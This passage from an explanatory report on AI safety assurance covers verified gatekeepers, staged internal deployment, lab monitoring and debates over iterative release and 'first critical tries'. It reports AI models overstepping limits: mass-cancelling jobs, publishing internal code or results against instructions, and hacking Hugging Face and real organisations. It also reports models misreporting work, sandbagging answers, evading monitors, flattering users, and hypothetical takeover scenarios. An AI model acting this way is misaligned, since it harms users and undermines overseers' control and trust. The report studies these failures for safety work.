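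The supporter's main reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a world model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, researchers could show that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell, without simulating a body. If they couldn't show this, they would refuse to synthesise the virus's DNA. They would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but they would err on the side of safety.

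This answers Dickson's demand for a complete simulation, though biologists can't yet reliably carry out the narrower check either. The check would also cover only the chosen property. A sequence that can't enter human cells by itself might still encode a toxin or a crop pathogen. Each of those dangers would need its own specification, and nobody can prove that the list is complete.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to check them. But people may be unable to read a model inside an AI's network, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when modelling human behaviour. An attacker also needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to be right about every plan it approves.

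Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather engineers spent the time thinking directly about what could go wrong. The supporter replies that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes people write them down where others can check them. That is an advantage, but the written assumptions can still be false, and a proof may make people too confident in them.

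The two sides disagree less about chatbots than their essay titles suggest. The supporter concedes that natural language is too open-ended for this approach and recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists already understand well. That concession matters because most frontier models are general-purpose systems that people talk to.

### The British programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. According to Ammann, who succeeded him, the programme's aims when it began in early 2024 were to show that frontier AI could do economically useful work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

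Both aims have since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so there was less reason to pay for specialised ones. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. In 2026 it also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems such as energy networks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says events had disproved the idea that dangerous general-purpose AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

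The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. In its current call for proposals, ARIA offers to fund teams that use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each result.

This change doesn't show that a gatekeeper can't work, since the programme abandoned the attempt before it could find out. But success would now mean a verified firewall, which would make a dangerous model less able to do damage. That is worth having whatever the model is like, but a lab couldn't use it to learn whether its own model was likely to attack the firewall.

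### Weaker guarantees from a model's internals

Some researchers still hope to prove things about networks themselves, using what interpretability reveals. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) trained very small one-layer transformers, simple relatives of the networks behind chatbots, to pick the largest number from a list. They wanted to prove a lower limit on how often such a network was right.

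One way to prove how a network behaves is to run it on every possible input. If the input is a list of four numbers that can each take 64 values, there are about 17 million lists, which a computer can manage. But if the input is a prompt of 20 tokens that can each take 100,000 values, there are 10^100 prompts, which is too many to run. A proof for a language model therefore has to use some understanding of how the network works to cover many inputs at once.

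*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to turn an understanding of a network into a proof about its accuracy. Researchers write a program that uses the network's weights and an explanation of how they work to calculate an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. A good explanation shortens the calculation or brings the guaranteed accuracy closer to the true one, while a false explanation gives a poor guarantee, however plausible it sounds. This makes the method a useful check in interpretability, where researchers often have to judge an explanation by how well it seems to fit.

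Gross and colleagues found that more understanding did lead to shorter proofs, but they also found a problem that will probably get worse in larger networks. No explanation covers everything a network does, and a proof has to assume that all the unexplained parts push the answer in the worst possible direction. Suppose that 1,000 such parts can each change a score by up to 0.01. Together they could change it by as much as 10, although the typical total is at most about 0.3 if their effects are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The proof still has to allow for a change of 10, which may be too large for it to guarantee anything useful.

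(A guarantee about average accuracy is also a long way from a guarantee of safety, since an attacker can look for the inputs on which the network fails.)

Gross and colleagues suggest reasoning about what typically happens instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, has pursued this idea for outputs too rare to appear in a sample. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer only when some internal score exceeds 5, and that on ordinary inputs the score follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. A test on 1,000 inputs would almost certainly show no dangerous answers, but we can calculate from the curve that about 3 in 10 million inputs would produce one.

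An estimate of this kind uses the model's internal calculations, whereas the forecasts by Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a sample. It can still be wrong. If one input in a million contains a secret phrase that raises the score to 10, the true rate is more than four times the rate estimated from the curve. Researchers would like to calculate the distribution of scores from the weights, so that a mechanism that responds to such a phrase would affect the estimate even if the phrase never appeared in a test. For a frontier model, that would require much of the understanding that interpretability researchers have not yet achieved.

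### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, proof took so much effort that most companies ignored it. Ammann notes that this effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. But in 2026 AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of very difficult mathematical results, and the same skill applies to software.

It is unusually safe to leave this work to an AI that nobody fully trusts. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one. If the checker is sound and accepts the proof, the theorem holds, even if the model that found it was trying to deceive its developers. Few other kinds of evidence about AI can be trusted without trusting the model that produced them. When one model grades another's behaviour, for example, the result depends on how good and honest the grader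 is.

But the checker doesn't verify that the theorem is the one people needed. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of patients by age, and specifies only that the ages in the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and this is easy to prove. The company also has to require that the output contain exactly the same patients as the input. This omission is obvious once someone points it out, but the specification of a payment system or a web browser could have thousands of less obvious ones.

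In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the difference between what people want and what a program does the "intent gap", and regards closing it as the key challenge for AI-written code. The remedy depends on the stakes. A few tests may be enough to reveal a misunderstanding in minor software, while critical software may justify a full specification and a proof. Lahiri reports that AI-written checks on programs' results have already caught real bugs that earlier methods missed.

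AI can help with specifications as well as proofs, for instance by producing examples that meet the specification but look wrong to the person who wrote it. But no checker can confirm that the AI has produced every example that matters, so a model could deliberately leave a gap in the specification. Ammann concludes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit with particular care.

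Labs can benefit soonest by verifying the ordinary software around a model, such as the sandbox that contains it or the program that decides which tools it may use. This software has much clearer specifications than good behaviour. A lab might prove that no program inside the sandbox can send data out of it, and the proof would hold however intelligent the model was. The hardware would still need protection, since Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

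People would also have to set the sandbox up correctly. When Mythos 5 attacked real organisations during AISI's test, the testers had left its internet access on. A proof that the sandbox always enforced its settings would not have stopped the attacks, because the settings allowed internet access.

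## What does staged internal use add, and what does it risk?

A lab that can't prove a model safe can still limit the damage if the model turns out to be unsafe. It can start with few users, give the model few powers, watch what happens, and widen access only if the results are good. This produces a record of the model doing real work, which no artificial test can offer. But that work has real effects, so the lab needs some evidence of safety before it starts.

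### Five stages and what each requires

Labs divide the process differently. The table gives a reasonable sequence and what a lab should have to show before each stage begins.

| Stage | What the model can now affect | What the lab should show first |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated testing | The test environment, and anything it might connect to | The isolation would hold even if the model tried to get out, and staff can stop a test quickly |
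| Use by a few staff | Selected company files and tools | Tests found no sign that the model would turn on the company, and monitors catch misbehaviour that staff plant on purpose |
| Wide internal use | Most company systems, often with little supervision | The model has done many long, realistic tasks, and staff can explain every serious incident |
| Use by chosen partners | Other organisations' systems | The partners know about past incidents and can supervise the model |
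| General release | People with every kind of purpose | The safeguards withstand skilled attackers, and the evidence covers people and tasks unlike the lab's own |

In the first stage the lab relies on isolation, because it knows little about the model. Later it has to rely more on the model's behaviour, since a model that can't reach anything is of little use to an engineer. The lab should decide in advance which results would stop it from moving to the next stage, because staff usually want to use a better model and may be too quick to explain away a bad result that arrives on the day of the decision.

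Drug trials also widen exposure in steps, but a drug stays the same from one phase to the next, while a lab may retrain its model several times during internal use. Drug companies also need a regulator's permission to begin trials in people, whereas labs have mostly decided for themselves when to begin internal use. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists controls on internal deployment and training among the gaps in regulation.

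Labs have not always arranged outside checks before wide internal use. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one AI company said that outsiders had finished testing for scheming, hacking ability and awareness of being tested before wide internal use, while another said that outside tests came afterwards. Testing afterwards can still protect customers, but it does not protect people whom the model could harm from inside the company.

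### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Anthropic used to let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. Early signs of Mythos Preview's abilities worried the company enough to add a 24-hour review, mainly to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. As Anthropic describes it, only a small group could use the model that day, and the company kept it out of the coding tools that let a model act on internal systems. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments at the same time:

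- They ran a large automated audit and also tested a version of the model whose internal awareness of being tested they had suppressed.
- They replayed a week of real requests to the company's coding agents with the new model.
- They tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.
- They tested for sandbagging, for skill at evading safeguards, and for the ability to reason without writing anything down.
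- They reviewed its recent behaviour in training.

The team combined its findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before they opened the coding tools to the model.

The reviewers found no evidence that the model consistently pursued a misaligned goal, and they recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor detecting it. It also sometimes claimed to have done steps it had skipped, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong.

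Over the following weeks of internal use, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents. When a researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation job, it shut down all similar jobs across the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. An early version posted internal code on a public website against the user's wishes. In another case, the model got the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its submitted answer should not be too accurate.

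Anthropic acknowledges that the review caught none of the most worrying behaviour. The automated auditor struggled to imitate very long tasks, and rare faults appear only when the model runs many tasks. A small group of testers also couldn't cover the variety of situations that arose in later use, and the one-day deadline encouraged the team to focus on the most blatant failures. Anthropic had seen loosely similar behaviour during training but did not know what form it would take in real use.

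The chance of finding a rare fault depends heavily on the number of tasks. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 tasks. A review of 5,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of revealing it. If staff then give the model 20,000 tasks a day for six weeks, they should expect to see it about eight times. Wide internal use is therefore very likely to reveal the fault, but only after it has affected the company.

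The reviewers' conclusion may still have been correct. Anthropic still believes that the model had no hidden goal and was trying, by unwanted means, to finish tasks users had given it. The team had mostly looked for signs that the model would turn against the company, but the harm came from its being too determined to complete its work. Catching a model willing to steal keys is worth a day's delay, so Anthropic has good reason to repeat the review, as it intends to. It also plans to rehearse the tests on earlier versions and run more of them inside its real coding tools.

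### A better model can be a greater risk

Anthropic changed the model's training several times because of what it saw. Nearly all the incidents, including the most severe, involved earlier versions, and Anthropic found no clear attempt by the final version to hide what it had done. That is encouraging, but such attempts had always been rare, with automated monitoring finding clear ones in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. If the old rate was one in a million, Anthropic would need about three million clean transcripts from the final version to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

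Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, but says it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. Staff found the model so reliable that they gave it more powers and checked on it less often. If a new model causes harm half as often per task, but staff give it five times as many tasks that could go badly wrong, there will be two and a half times as many harmful incidents.

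Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) object in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that climbers choose their risks, whereas most people will be more like passengers on an aircraft that depends on AI. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with climbers, although the added risk from greater use can still outweigh the benefit of greater care. They also argue that testing before deployment is necessary but can no longer be the main means of control, and they want labs to rely more on staged access, live monitoring, good incident handling and repeated authorisation.

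Regularly renewing permission for internal use deserves more attention than it usually gets. A lab that approves a model for short, supervised tasks has not gathered evidence about leaving it to work alone overnight, yet staff can gradually start using it that way without anyone deciding to allow it. If permission expired after a few weeks, someone would have to check how staff were using the model before renewing it.

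### Project Glasswing

The partners that received Mythos Preview in April 2026 maintain important software and belong to a programme called Project Glasswing. The terms allow them to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitors for three kinds of activity: clearly forbidden work, such as writing a computer worm; high-risk work that sometimes has a good purpose, such as developing a way to exploit a flaw; and common security work that someone could misuse, such as searching for flaws.

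The monitors do not block any of this, because the partners need to do much of it to defend their systems. In models for general release, Anthropic plans to block the forbidden work and, in many or most cases, the high-risk work too. The partners' experience can therefore show how useful the model is to defenders, and perhaps how often the monitors raise false alarms. It can't show whether blocking would stop criminals, because Anthropic chose partners it trusted and blocked nothing.

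A small pilot with outside partners produced no reports of serious alignment incidents. This is weak evidence, since such incidents were rare even in Anthropic's much wider internal use. Anthropic urged the partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction. The choice was sensible, but a less cautious lab with the same policy could have sold the model to everyone without breaking its own rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI was also releasing models to selected partners first.

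### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026 OpenAI explained why it had paused internal use of its model for very long tasks. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way to continue. In one internal test it published a result on a public website, despite instructions to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result, but other people had already seen it and used it in their own work.

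The company's existing safeguards mostly judged one action at a time. Over hours or days, a model can take many actions that each look acceptable but lead to something that nobody would have approved. OpenAI responded in several steps:

1. It paused internal use of the model.
2. It wrote new tests based on the failures.
3. It trained the model further, partly to help it remember instructions during long tasks.
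4. It built a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause the work and alert the user, and it made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.
5. It replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place.
6. It restored limited access and continued to monitor the model.

In the replays, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

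OpenAI took these steps in a sensible order, and because it had limited access from the start, it could stop before more people depended on the model. The evidence for restarting was weaker. OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind, so catching them again is little evidence that the safeguards would catch other kinds of failure. The model also did not always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay. And OpenAI does not report how many tasks the model ran during the weeks without a serious incident, so outsiders cannot calculate what failure rate those weeks rule out.

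OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every kind of behaviour, but it could still have made long tasks a larger part of its testing before anyone used the model. It knew that it had built the model for unusually long tasks. Anthropic had reported the same weakness in its own tests three months earlier.

### When a test causes the harm

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and tools. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, report that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI disclosed its models' role days later. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, so containing them depended more on the isolation around them.

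According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the test. An internal team had noticed related activity about a month before. OpenAI later wrote that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The monitor did raise an alert, so a better monitor alone would not have been enough. The staff also needed a rule for handling alerts they could not explain.

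OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring the company has adopted, in which probes run on every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

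*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes further measures that OpenAI announced in November. The company trains models without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. For research tasks, staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

Detection and human judgement could therefore take an hour, while stopping the model takes seconds. An hour may be fast enough to stop a long attack, such as those by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest simulated network, which typically took more than 15 hours. But a model can delete a database in a few seconds. The lab needs to withhold the power to cause that kind of harm, or keep copies of whatever the model could destroy.

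Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, said their models had hacked real systems in tests before release. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after Mythos 5 acted against real people during one of the institute's tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it tightened control of internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. After these changes, it was able to resume most of its evaluations by October.

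Unlike the men who took TGN1412, the people at Hugging Face had not volunteered for a test, and they were not users of the models that attacked them. Because a system can harm people before anyone has used it, a lab needs some assurance even before its first dangerous test, when it has almost no evidence from the model itself. It can test smaller models and earlier versions, assume that the new model will be somewhat more capable than those tests suggest, and give it nothing that would make an escape disastrous.

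### How well do staff stand for the public?

A lab's staff differ from the public, so internal use without a serious incident is stronger evidence of safety for some kinds of harm than for others.

The record of internal use is least useful as evidence about misuse. Nearly all employees mean well, and a criminal among them would have good reason to avoid a system that the employer monitors. Even a year of internal use would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the safeguards could stop a determined attacker from getting help with a weapon. Only red-teaming can provide that evidence before release.

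Staff also find different errors from those that would harm the public. An engineer may notice a flaw in the model's code and fix it without reporting it, while a beginner would run the code. Few employees will ask for help with a benefits claim in their second language. None is a lonely 14-year-old who talks to the model every night, and even a million programming tasks completed without a problem can't show how the model would treat that child.

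Internal use can also miss rare faults because it involves too few people. A fault might affect only one user in 10,000, perhaps because it depends on an unusual medical condition or way of writing. Even if the lab's 5,000 employees were a perfect random sample of the public, there would be about a 61% chance that the fault affected none of them. Among 500 million users, it would affect about 50,000. A lab can reduce this problem by paying people of different ages, occupations and languages to use the model before release, but it can't hire enough of them to find every fault this rare.

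For misalignment, internal use can be a harder test than ordinary public use. Employees give the model longer tasks and more powerful tools, and it works near things a misaligned model might target, such as its own weights and the code that trains its successors. Good behaviour there is some evidence that the model will behave well in a chat window. This evidence is weaker if the lab monitors its own systems far more closely than customers will monitor theirs, because a model may behave well only where it predicts that someone would notice misbehaviour.

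Staff may be the best judges of whether a model can do the lab's own research. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and the most important reason was the staff's daily experience of working with it. The model did so well on formal tests of research skill that the tests could no longer settle the question. The company admits that the basis for such a judgement is hard to explain to outsiders. Its employees also had a stake in the answer, though it isn't obvious which way this would bias them.

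### Risks during development

The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge while labs are still developing their models. Training increasingly lets a model run code and use tools, so an unfinished model can do some of the same damage as a finished one. Training can also reward a model for solving a task in a way the lab did not intend, which can make the model more likely to do so again. Axios reports that OpenAI found cases of such rewards in its own training.

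Some labs have therefore started taking precautions earlier. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to study how the models behaved. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. It now thinks labs should have to document their safety arguments before they continue training a frontier model.

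Anthropic is trying a delay at a later point, which it calls an experiment. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make future models more capable. There is a good argument for treating such research separately from other internal use. Somebody will probably notice and restore a spreadsheet that a model damages, but a subtle fault in the code that trains the next model may outlast the model that introduced it, and investigators may look for the cause in the wrong place.

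A delay is useful only if the lab learns something from it. If staff tested the model on 5,000 tasks a day and found no failures, one day would give a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 1,700 tasks, and 14 days would lower it to about one in 23,000. Two weeks would also leave time for the long tasks that Anthropic's reviewers could not fit into a 24-hour review, but it is still too short to reveal harms that build up gradually. For example, reviewers may check a new model's code carefully for the first two weeks and begin to approve it without reading it in the third month.

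## Should a lab release a system in order to learn whether it is safe?

Using a model internally, even for a long time, teaches a lab little about how the model will behave with people unlike the lab's own staff. OpenAI has argued for years that labs should learn this through iterative deployment, or release in small steps. Critics reply that eventually a step will be too dangerous to learn from.

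### The case for small steps

OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes an early form of the policy. The company gave new models to a small group of users first, tested new uses with a few customers, and reviewed safety incidents afterwards. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) adds that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to adapt and make rules while the stakes are relatively low.

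By 2025 the argument depended on a view of how AI develops. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it once expected a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. All a lab can do before such a jump is practise, by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI says it did in 2019 when it at first withheld its text generator GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If the risks of a future model became unacceptable, OpenAI might limit it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had developed.

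Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this history. He says the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. He also thinks the new statement inclines the company to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy-lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025). GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but nobody knew that beforehand. If a lab treats every harmless release as proof that it was too careful, it will keep relaxing its precautions until a release does serious harm.

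The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He supports iterative deployment for now, but only if labs also use it to work out when to stop. He doubts that progress will be smooth enough for labs to learn in time, because a new model may bring threats that the old precautions don't address. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest simulated network supports him, since one dangerous ability can arrive almost at once even when overall progress is steady.

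Mowshowitz adds that a release changes what other people do. OpenAI learned a great deal from releasing ChatGPT, but the release also set off a rush of investment in language models, which probably left everyone less time to apply the lessons.

### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

In April 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). On Thursday 24 April the company began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks it used before release:

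- Automated tests covered mathematics, programming, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which mostly concerned malicious users, did not stop the release.
- A small number of ordinary users tried the update, and they seemed to like it.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length. Some said that it felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported flattery.

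OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please, but the company's release process didn't test for it. When good figures conflicted with a few experts' vague unease, the company relied on the figures.

The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how ChatGPT praised hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for encouragement. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and users' comments that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

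Several changes that had each looked beneficial seem to have caused the problem together. One rewarded the model for the kind of answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. The trial with ordinary users had the same weakness, because it measured how much people liked the model when the fault was that its answers were too flattering. A larger trial of the same kind would have produced the same wrong result with more statistical certainty.

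OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the only evidence was its testers' judgement. In some cases it planned to let volunteers try a model before its release.

Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly say that within days users exposed a fault the tests had missed, and that OpenAI quickly withdrew the update. But the company didn't need hundreds of millions of people to find it. Its testers had already sensed that something was off, and a simple test for flattery is easy to write. A tester could show the model the same bad poem twice, once as her own work and once as a stranger's, and compare its opinions. Five days of use also mainly reveals harms that people notice quickly, and a user who was delighted to hear that he should leave his job had no reason to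 complain that week.

### The first critical try

OpenAI could withdraw the update because the model had no way to prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known critics of AI development, is concerned with systems that could stop their developers from withdrawing them. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he discusses the "first critical try", the first time people run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He argues that they can gather information from weaker systems beforehand, but must succeed on this try because nobody would be left to correct a mistake.

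*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) returns to the argument, with space probes as its main example. An error can disable the system meant to correct it, as happened with NASA's Viking 1 lander. Engineers built the lander so that they could correct its software by radio from Earth. In 1982, after six years of successful operation on Mars, they sent an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact.

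More careful work on Earth could probably have prevented the Viking error, as one reader objected, but this supports Yudkowsky's point that such work has to come before the mistake. A stronger objection is that the AI case is different because a probe can't deliberately damage its own antenna or wait for a good moment to do so. If anything, that difference makes the AI case worse. Yudkowsky compares testing weak AI systems to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. Repaying the ten dollars is weak evidence of honesty, because a thief would also have repaid it.

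Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, points out that people constantly rely on assumptions that would be fatal if false. The first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try, since the water might contain poison, but nobody worries because that is so unlikely. People also sometimes do difficult things correctly the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in conditions that are safer but similar enough. The frightening part of the argument is therefore the claim that weak AI systems are not similar enough to strong ones for such practice to work.

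Carlsmith also asks whether a critical try has to happen at all. He ties it to the point at which AIs could disempower humanity if they tried, and considers several ways to reach it:

- One AI could take over alone. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent this, and should try to, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system.
- Several AIs could take over together. This is harder to prevent, because defending against one very capable AI will probably require others, which might join it.
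- Many AIs could seek power at around the same time without any agreement, perhaps during a war. Keeping them from communicating would not prevent this. If their attempts came further apart, people would have more time to deal with each one.

The last two possibilities are difficult for a lab that judges its releases one at a time, because a model might be harmless by itself and still help create a group of systems that people could not control. Carlsmith adds that people may not know when they have reached a critical try.

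### Do weaker systems teach enough?

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, responds to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Barak expects AI to improve continuously, with different skills passing the human level at different times. If alignment methods are failing, he expects to see increasingly large accidents long before one that kills everyone. He also expects society to have better AI to defend itself with. He thinks that if it all ends badly, people will have "had many shots and missed them all".

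Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the need to apply lessons from systems that can't kill anyone to systems that can. The discussion of Barak's essay includes an analogy from Yudkowsky and Soares in which a colleague called Bob is made the pretend dictator of a town. His neighbours can still throw him out, so this is a poor test of what he would do with a real country and an army. Barak answers that there will be many Bobs. One will do an intern's work, a later one will run a team, and others may run a town and then a province. He argues that for the analogy to work, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else.

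This is a good reply to the idea that danger will come without any warning, but it is weaker against a model that can hide its aims. Another participant describes a case in which AIs learn to hide their aims at one level of ability but can take over only at a much higher one. Researchers could then study only the systems below the first level, which are bad at hiding and may differ from more capable systems in important ways. Releasing more systems between the two levels would produce a long record of good behaviour and no information about the danger.

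But a model would need a reason to wait. Barak thinks a model is unlikely to hold back so that a later generation can act, because it would have to care about what its successor achieved. Labs often replace models within months, so a model that cared only about its own success might do better to act early, even with a poor chance of succeeding, and that would give people a warning. But copies of one model can gain power during those months as users give them more access, and some models might share their successors' aims.

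The 2026 attacks on real organisations support one of Barak's points, because they happened while people could still stop the models and improve their precautions. But finding a model that is too determined to finish its task is little evidence of how easily a lab would find one that was waiting to act.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, takes a middle position in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that there will be a critical try but thinks researchers can learn a lot from experiments before it. He worries that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures in the market won't force them to solve it in time. This is a serious problem for iterative deployment. GPT-4o's flattery annoyed customers, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to correct it, but a hidden aim that never affected ordinary work would not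 reduce a company's sales.

Samuel Marks, who ran Anthropic's audits for hidden aims, argues in a reply to Yudkowsky's 2026 essay that the disagreement is one of degree. In his view, each level of ability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and work on weaker systems can reduce it. How much that work helps depends on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time, and how closely the weak systems resemble the strong ones. Neither side has a way to measure that resemblance. A lab that cites the safety of its last release as evidence about the next should at least say which failures it expects to look the same in both, and why.

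### When can a lab learn from release?

Suppose a fault seriously harms h people a day. If the lab takes d days to notice the fault and u days to undo it, the lesson costs about

h × (d + u)

people harmed. If GPT-4o's flattery had seriously harmed 100 people a day, with about three days to notice it and two to withdraw the update, the lesson would have cost 500. Had OpenAI taken six months to notice, it would have cost more than 18,000.

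The formula shows what has to be true for a lab to learn from release at an acceptable price:

1. The failure shows up small before it shows up large, so that h is not disastrous from the first day.
2. Someone notices it, or d has no limit.
3. The lab can undo it, or u has no limit.
4. The lesson carries over to the next system, or the lab will pay for it again.

Releasing a model to fewer people first reduces the number a fault can harm, but may make the fault harder to detect. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in a million, and one in ten of those harmed reports it. Among 500 million users, it would harm about 500 people and produce about 50 reports. A trial with 1% of those users would harm about five people, but would have only a 39% chance of producing any reports. The lab can improve its chance of finding the fault by asking people in the trial what happened to them instead of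 waiting for reports.

The conditions give different answers for different dangers.

| Case | Small before large? | Noticed? | Can the lab undo it? | Does the lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Usually | Yes, although ratings may hide it | It can withdraw the model, but not the advice | Mostly |
| Help with weapons | Not reliably | Only if monitoring catches it | Not once someone has the knowledge | Partly |
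| A model that waits for its chance | No | Probably not | Perhaps not | Doubtful |
| Published weights | Depends on the fault | Often not by the lab | No | Yes, but the old copies remain |

Flattery comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but a failure that is small across millions of users can still be severe for one of them, as the reply about hunger shows.

A lab can't wait until after release to find out whether its system helps people make biological weapons, because anyone who gets such help will try to keep it secret and the first clear sign might be an epidemic. The lab can still learn something about how attackers behave, since it might see failed attempts in its records and use them to improve its safeguards. If a model makes a lesser crime such as fraud easier, many people will lose small sums and report it, and the lab can close accounts and train the next model to refuse.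 A lab could therefore reasonably learn about fraud from release while requiring strong evidence about biological weapons beforehand.

**A model that waits** to misbehave fails the first condition almost by definition, and every month of good behaviour may lead people to give it more power. It may also fail the third, since a capable model might copy itself elsewhere or interfere with the people trying to shut it down. Release could still expose such a model if it slips up, which is a reason to investigate small signs of deception thoroughly and not simply train them away. In the discussion of Barak's essay, one participant complains that developers already patch individual failures without fixing the underlying problem, which, if true, wastes whatever warning those failures provide.

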